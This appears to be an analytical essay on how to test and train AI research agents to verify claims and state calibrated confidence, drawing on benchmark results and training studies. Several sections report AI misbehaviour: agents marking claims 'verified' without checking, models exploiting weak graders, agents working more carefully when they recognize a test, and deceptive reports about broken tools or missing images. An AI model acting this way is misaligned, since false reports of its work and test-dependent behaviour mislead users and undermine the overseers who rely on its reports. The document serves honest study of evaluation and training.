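Suppose the document has 200 claims, and the agent can check 120 of them with its tools but not the other 80. A fifth of each group is false. The agent marks 110 claims "verified". The log supports a mark if it shows that the agent checked that claim, that the check could have failed, and that the result agrees with the mark. The log supports 88 of these 110 marks.

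| The agent's mark | Checkable claims | Uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, and the log supports it | 88 | 0 |
| Verified, but the log doesn't support it | 8 | 14 |
| Contradicted, and the log supports it | 18 | 0 |
| Could not check | 6 | 66 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

The agent actually checked 106 of the 120 checkable claims, or 88%, and recognized 66 of the 80 uncheckable ones, or 83%. The log supports 88 of its 110 "verified" marks, or 80%, which is consistent with a long-run rate between about 72% and 86%. The range would be wider if the mistakes came in clusters, as when one unread page leads to five false marks.

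Suppose that 86 of the 88 supported claims are true, along with 17 of the 22 unsupported ones. Overall, 94% of the "verified" claims are true, so a test of accuracy alone would overstate how well the agent verifies. The unsupported claims are true 77% of the time, no better than the 80% for the document as a whole, so the "verified" label gives readers no extra reason to believe them.

The planted errors also provide an estimate of f, the chance that a false claim passes a check. The agent passed two of the 20 false claims it checked, so f is about 10%. With only 20 cases, the true value could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 32%. Without planted errors, an agent could look thorough by filling its log with checks that never fail.

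Any of the 22 unsupported marks may be an honest mistake rather than a lie. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment when it reports. Suppose the log records a failed software test, but the agent reports that every test passed. The agent may have misread the result. If its reasoning just before the report includes "One test failed", the evidence of dishonesty is much stronger, assuming the written reasoning reflects what the model concluded. Without such evidence, Xiao and colleagues would call the case inconclusive. A reader who relied on the mark is misled either way, but a developer needs to know whether the agent misread the result or misreported it.

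### How an idle agent can win

If the tester reduces all this to one number, the share of claims without an unsupported "verified" mark, the agent in the example scores 178 out of 200, or 89%. An agent that opens nothing and marks every claim "could not check" would score 100%.

It is better to count the justified marks. The first agent then scores 172 out of 200, or 86%, while the idle one scores 40%, getting credit only for the 80 uncheckable claims. But the score depends on how many of the claims are uncheckable. If 180 of the 200 were, the idle agent would score 90%. The tester should therefore also report the share of checkable claims that the agent checked and the share of planted errors it caught, which are both zero for the idle agent. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend reporting task performance, honesty bugs and inconclusive cases separately, with the denominator for each.

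### What current tests measure

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. In launching it, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses none, a model should answer even with a 10% chance of being right. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%.

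The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The test therefore measures what a model does from memory, not how well an agent verifies claims. A model that can detect when its memory is unreliable may be more likely to search when it can, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test whether it does.

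Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This isn't the share of answers that are wrong. The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For three other models, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough information to compare wrong answers with right ones:

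| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Right, out of all questions | about 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | about 17% | about 5% | about 2% |
| Net score | 48 | 54 | 46 |

(The 65% for Claude follows from its net score. If a is the share it got right, then a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48.)

Claude got more questions right than either Gemini model but also gave far more wrong answers. Carbon leads when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but Argon does better when the penalty is more than about four times the reward.

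A low hallucination rate alone is poor evidence of knowledge, because a model can get one by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, however few it can. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an older version of the test. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, although some may be sincere mistakes.

ReportBench tests something closer to what a research agent does. It compares the cited statements in an agent's report with their sources and checks the uncited statements against the web. Without the second check, an agent could improve its score by citing only its safest claims. But a tester would still need the logs to tell whether the agent ran the checks mentioned in its report.

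Some tests of professional work now penalize fabrication heavily. Artificial Analysis explains that in Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks, a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. That seems right for legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a filing, but an all-or-nothing score can't show whether an agent made one such mistake or 20.

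### Hidden criteria and missing options

A test's design can also cause bad results. Bronder kept GLM-5.2 as the player in the text-adventure game and varied other parts of the test. A second model narrated the game and translated the player's words into commands. The game's software tracked whether the player had completed the quest, so no model had to judge the player's final verdict.

At first, players didn't know what counted as completing the quest. In 18 of 59 games, they ended with a false verdict, usually that they had completed it. Bronder then added one sentence explaining that only a particular move completes the quest and that declaring it complete does nothing. In 58 games with that sentence, players gave no false verdicts, and they tried the move in 42 games, up from four.

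Part of the improvement came from players giving fewer verdicts. Before the change, they ended 43 games with a verdict, and 18 of those verdicts were false. After it, they ended only ten games with a verdict, and none were false. If the error rate had stayed at 42%, the chance of ten verdicts without an error would have been less than 1%, so the sentence probably improved accuracy too. No player completed the quest in either version.

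The word "verified" could cause the same confusion, since an agent may use it more loosely than the tester does. The tester should give the agent the definition in at least one version of the test. If the unsupported marks then disappear, the agent had probably misunderstood the word; otherwise, the marks have another cause.

Which verdicts are available also matters. In an early series, players could end a game only by calling the quest complete or unreachable, and they did so in 38 of 40 games. After Bronder added "incomplete", players chose it in 28 of 40 games with the same starting positions and chose one of the two stronger verdicts in only seven. The two series ran at different times, so something else may have changed. "Incomplete" was also never wrong in this game, so players may have been choosing the safe option, like an agent that marks everything "could not check".

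Results also varied between identical runs. Bronder ran four starting positions ten times each, and in three of them no single outcome occurred in eight or more runs. A tester who ran each position once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. All these results come from one player model in one invented world. The sizes of the effects probably won't carry over to research agents, but rerunning a test and varying its instructions takes little effort.

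### When the grader makes mistakes

Many tests use a language model as the grader, and its errors can make the difference between two agents look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader reads the logs of the agent with 110 "verified" claims, where 80% of the "verified" marks are supported. If the grader accepts 95% of the supported marks and 30% of the unsupported ones, it will accept about 90 marks, or 82%. For a second agent whose marks were all supported, it would accept 95%. The measured difference between the agents would be 13 points, although the real difference is 20.

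The tester can correct for this by having people label a sample of the marks, estimating both acceptance rates from it, and calculating

true rate = (accepted rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the grader's acceptance rate for supported marks and f is its rate for unsupported ones. In the example, (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) gives 0.80. The correction fails if the grader treats agents differently, for example by favoring longer answers or its own answers. Bronder also cites research in which reordering the options changed models' verdicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like. That is one commentator's impression, but an agent with this skill could raise its score without checking anything more.

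Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In part of Bronder's study, two people agreed on only 19 of 28 cases. Clearer rules made the second person take longer but didn't improve agreement much.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that its October update to AA-Omniscience revised ambiguous or erroneous questions. For another of its tests, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) corrected the answers to two of 25 questions and replaced the grading model. The new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

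Software can also record the wrong thing. One of Bronder's players wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the translating model recorded that the player had ended the game and declared the quest complete with 75% confidence. Of 256 recorded endings in one series, 11 were not clearly the player's own decision, and 10 of those were counted as claims of success. A tester should read the original log whenever a result is surprising.

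The term "hallucination rate" can mislead because tests calculate it differently. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model a rate of 51%. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because it comes from a different test. The denominator alone can make a large difference, since Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% rate would be under 5% if it were a share of all questions.

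### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may work more carefully when it suspects a test. Bronder cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, who found that models could recognize evaluations more often than chance. Suppose the log supports 95% of an agent's "verified" marks when it recognizes a test and 70% otherwise. If the agent recognizes 60% of tests, it will score 85% in testing, but the log will support only 70% of the marks that users see.

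More realistic tests would help, but a company could also take a random sample of its agent's everyday jobs and calculate the share of "verified" marks that the logs support, provided that users agree to let auditors read the logs. Unlike the Brier score, ECE and AUC, this measure doesn't require anyone to know which claims are true.

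## Training agents to check claims and state calibrated confidence

A developer who can score an agent's confidence can also use the score as a reward in training. How much an agent needs such training may depend on its tools. Xuan and colleagues distinguished evidence tools from verification tools and measured how each kind affects an agent's confidence in its wrong answers.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It could search for answers to general-knowledge questions (NQ and HotpotQA) and run code for mathematics problems (the other three sets below). It first answered from memory, then with the tool, and finally with the tool after reinforcement learning. The table gives its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions.

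| Questions | Tool | From memory | With the tool | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |

The model became more confident in its mistakes when it used search and less confident when it used code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as a reason for confidence. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

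The model used search only for general knowledge and code only for mathematics, so the subject may explain part of the difference. It is also far smaller than the models behind commercial research agents. It was very confident in its mistakes, with even the lowest figure in the table at 86%. Running code reduced this overconfidence somewhat but didn't come close to eliminating it.

### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

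Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. If q is the stated confidence, then

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

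reward for a wrong answer = −q²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual confidence. If p is 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average and stating 100% scores 0.40. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

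Some other penalties for bad confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right can expect an average score of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero.

RLCR has a milder version of the same problem. Xuan and colleagues point out that with zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn zero. If a hard question gives the model only a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt is worth 0.01, hardly more than a deliberate error. They therefore propose a "margin-separated" reward, which always gives a right answer at least one point:

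reward for a right answer = 1 + B₁[1 − (1 − q)²]

reward for a wrong answer = −B₂q²

B₁ and B₂ are positive weights that the developer chooses. To find the best confidence, we differentiate the expected reward with respect to q and set the result to zero:

2pB₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)B₂q = 0

q = pB₁ / (pB₁ + (1 − p)B₂)

Unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong, the best confidence to state equals p only if B₁ = B₂. If p is 0.7, the model does best by stating 54% when B₂ is twice B₁ and 82% when B₁ is twice B₂. A developer who wants accurate percentages should therefore keep the weights equal. With both at 1, an honest attempt at the hard question is worth 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the model has a much stronger incentive to try.

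### What this training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence. Xuan and colleagues trained three search agents with the margin-separated reward, and the table includes the smallest.

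| Reward and test | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, calibration training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| RLCR, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Margin-separated, NQ | 0.528 | 0.303 | 43.1% | 45.5% |
| Margin-separated, SimpleQA-verified (not in training) | 0.610 | 0.192 | 34.8% | 36.6% |

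The reward improved calibration much more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Xuan and colleagues also trained their smallest agent with RLCR. Its ECE on NQ fell to 0.091, far better than with the margin-separated reward, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. It apparently learned to give bad answers with low confidence, which the reward formula allows. Damani and colleagues did not see this drop in accuracy. Their model was larger and more accurate at the start, so it may have had less to gain from answering this way.

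An agent's ECE can fall without the agent learning anything about its own reliability. Xuan and colleagues gave their ordinary 3-billion-parameter agent a live web search engine instead of an old copy of Wikipedia. Its accuracy on SimpleQA-verified rose from 35% to 76%, and its ECE fell from 0.61 to about 0.21. The agent was nearly certain of almost everything in both cases, but with live search it was right more often, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by less.

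### Deciding when not to answer

A calibrated agent still has to decide whether to answer or abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests push models toward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score when

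p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of one point, the same as in AA-Omniscience's net score. For 75% the penalty is three, and for 90% it is nine. (The paper gives two as the penalty for 75%, but that would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

A research agent's confidence threshold could depend on how much an error would harm the reader. Kalai and colleagues think this harm is too hard to estimate for each question, and that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold works if the model is told what it is. One model can then score best at every threshold. If the instructions don't mention the penalty for errors, which model scores best will depend on whether the test favors caution or guessing.

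Models don't necessarily follow a threshold, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without a threshold, the model tended to answer when its confidence was at least about 39%. When given a threshold, it used both the threshold and its own confidence, but it gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence, in percentage points, offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

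### Recognizing questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered from the information supplied, however capable the model is. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem where the model must find x² + y but y is never defined. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable question, it earned one point for a right answer and lost one for "I don't know", while a wrong answer scored zero.

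| On the researchers' own test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Declined and explained what was missing | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| Declined answerable questions | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Answered answerable questions correctly | 48.8% | 57.2% |

When trained without unanswerable examples, the model declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. It declined 36.2% of answerable questions when training didn't penalize it for doing so. Prompting achieved most of the improvement without training. The untrained model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions when the prompt contained five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable.

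Liang and colleagues call this "calibrated abstention", but it differs from the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. If the model knows that a question has an answer, Liang's reward always favors guessing over "I don't know", even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. The reward teaches a model to notice missing information, which a research agent needs to do when it can't access a company's files, but not to withhold an answer it doubts.

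### Confidence during research and claim by claim

A research agent could also rate its confidence as it works, instead of only at the end. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their confidence after each search and again after the final answer. In an untrained model with 7 billion parameters, the rating after the last search was somewhat better calibrated than the final rating, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.557 compared with 0.633. The researchers then altered the internal state of a similar model at different points. Changes at the earlier rating affected the final rating up to five times as much as changes at the answer. The final rating therefore seems to largely repeat the earlier one, so agreement between them is poor evidence that the agent is right.

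DualStake rewards both ratings. The agent in effect bets its stated confidence, which it wins if the answer is right and loses if it is wrong, with stakes limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. For a simple right-or-wrong answer, the expected reward within those limits is

pq − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q

This rises with q whenever p is above 50%, so an agent with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 90% or more. If p is below 50%, it should state 10% or less. In theory, then, the reward trains an agent to sort its answers into likely and unlikely ones, not to state accurate percentages.

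In practice, it worked about as well as the alternatives. These are averages over eight sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 | 0.258 |
| Margin-separated | 33.5% | 0.300 | 0.684 | 0.299 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.220 |

The paper gives 0.647 as the average AUC for the margin-separated reward, but the eight scores it lists average 0.684. On another version of the same model, RLCR had an ECE of 0.134, lower than DualStake's 0.160. Rewarding the earlier rating also added little. When Xu and colleagues rewarded only the final rating, the ECE was 0.172 and the AUC was 0.700.

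A single confidence rating isn't much use for a report that makes 100 claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list its atomic claims, rate its confidence in each, and write its answer from the claims whose ratings pass a threshold. They first tried rewarding true claims and calibrated confidence together. As more of its claims became true, the model learned to be confident about everything, and about 95% of its ratings were above 0.9.

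They got better results by training the two skills separately. To teach confidence, they showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence ratings, and trained it to prefer the more accurate ratings. They then rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, without letting this reward affect the words and numbers that expressed confidence. Each true claim scored 0.4 and each false one scored -0.6, so making a claim raised the expected score only if the claim had more than a 60% chance of being true, which is the abstention rule with t = 0.6.

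The share of supported claims rose from 77.1% to 84.4% on FactBench, a set of realistic requests, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. On FactBench, the AUC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, compared with at most 0.621 when the researchers trained both skills together. The model still ranks a false claim above a true one about a third of the time. On biographies, its ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189.

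Liu and Wang both trained and tested the model with VeriScore, which compares claims with search results. Because VeriScore often can't settle obscure claims, the model may have learned partly to avoid claims that are hard to look up. A research agent trained this way could become too reluctant to report a true finding from a little-known archive.

### Making false reports unprofitable

Good confidence ratings don't stop an agent from claiming checks that it never ran. Suppose a grader prefers reports that mention thorough checking, so a false claim to have checked something adds b to the agent's reward. An auditor catches such a claim with probability a and subtracts a penalty F. The false claim is then worth b − aF on average, compared with zero for admitting that the check didn't happen. Honesty pays only if

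F > b/a

If b is 0.3 and the auditor catches 5% of false claims, the penalty has to be more than 6, which is very large when a perfect answer earns 1. The penalty would also be applied too rarely to give a clear signal. If 16 attempts all include a false claim, there is a 44% chance that the auditor catches none of them.

Catching more false claims works better than raising the penalty for them. If software compares each report with the execution record and catches 90% of the false claims, a penalty of 0.34 is enough. An agent's claim that it opened 40 sources should be easy to check this way, but a claim that it read a proof carefully is harder to check because the record shows only that the agent opened the file.

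A large penalty also makes the auditor's mistakes more harmful. If the auditor wrongly accuses 2% of agents that did run the check, a penalty of 6 lowers their reward by 0.12 on average, or 40% of the 0.3 they earned. Some agents might learn not to mention checks they ran.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model on tasks that it couldn't complete, such as coding work that needed missing hardware, questions that required a broken search tool, and requests about an image that wasn't there. This made false claims easier to catch, because any report of success had to be false. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The results below compare the trained model, gpt-5-thinking, with the earlier o3.

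| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI also used an automated monitor to read the models' reasoning in a sample of ordinary conversations. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

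### Rewarding confessions separately

Later in 2025, OpenAI tested a way to reward honesty without penalizing the original false claim. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and collect a reward while keeping what it gained from the bad behavior.

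In the terms used above, the model keeps b whether or not it confesses, so it loses nothing by admitting a false claim. In one example, OpenAI's model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It printed a word count after each sentence, apparently to satisfy the grader, but some counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

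Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke its instructions. If it had broken them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken its instructions. OpenAI's explanation, which it calls an assumption, is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story with evidence. If so, confession training can work even when the grader doesn't know what happened. OpenAI describes the experiments as small.

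An agent can't confess a mistake that it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. A log of tool calls would be more useful for finding a file that the agent overlooked. But a confession might reveal that the agent only skimmed a file it opened, which the log wouldn't show. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train away bad behavior, because a model could then avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding what it did.

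The GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra, released after this work, still made false reports in the tests described earlier. Nobody has tested the same models without the training, so those results don't show that it was useless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges remaining failures. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

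### Training for claims that nobody can grade

All the rewards for confidence require someone or something to grade the answer, so training is easiest for the claims that are easiest to check. If the grader makes mistakes, the agent learns to predict the grader instead of the truth. Suppose the grader passes a true claim with probability s and a false one with probability f. An agent that maximizes the RLCR reward will state a confidence of

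ps + (1 − p)f

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.4, it should state 68% for claims that have only a 50% chance of being true. Graders can also be too strict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match test can reject a valid answer that is missing from the answer key. Training on such a key would make an agent underconfident.

For many claims, developers can't reward an agent for giving the right probability because they can't find out whether the claim is true. For example, nobody outside a drug company may know whether it warned doctors in March. Developers hope that an agent trained on checkable claims will be equally careful with claims it can't be graded on.

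There is some evidence that calibration transfers to new questions. On six sets of questions that Damani and colleagues hadn't used in training, RLCR more than halved the ECE and raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.68. Agents that Xuan and colleagues trained on an old copy of Wikipedia were also better calibrated when they searched the live web. Abstain-R1 declined 91.4% of the unanswerable questions on one unfamiliar test, up from 82.3%, and 40.1% on another, up from 30.0%.

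But the transfer was far from complete. The RLCR model's ECE was seven times as high on the new questions as on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers. OpenAI's model improved greatly on tests with broken tools and missing images, which resembled its training, but it recognized only 53% of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range. Xuan and colleagues' reward lowered the ECE of a code-running agent on AIME 2025 from 0.687 to 0.519, which is still very high.

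Even the favorable results come from questions with known answers, because the researchers couldn't have scored answers to other questions. The results are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would treat a company's account of its own conduct. Most of the calibration studies also used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may transfer the skill better or worse.

A developer could train an agent to recognize when it has only someone's word for a claim. The developer can hide a document or disable a tool the agent would need to check the claim, so that "could not check" is certainly the correct label, whether or not the claim is true. These cases would not teach the agent how far to trust the source.

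To teach that, a developer could use old statements that courts or leaked documents later confirmed or refuted. But people rarely sue over statements they believe. If 60% of the company statements that reach court are false, but only 10% of all company statements are, an agent trained on the court cases would greatly overestimate how often other company statements are false.
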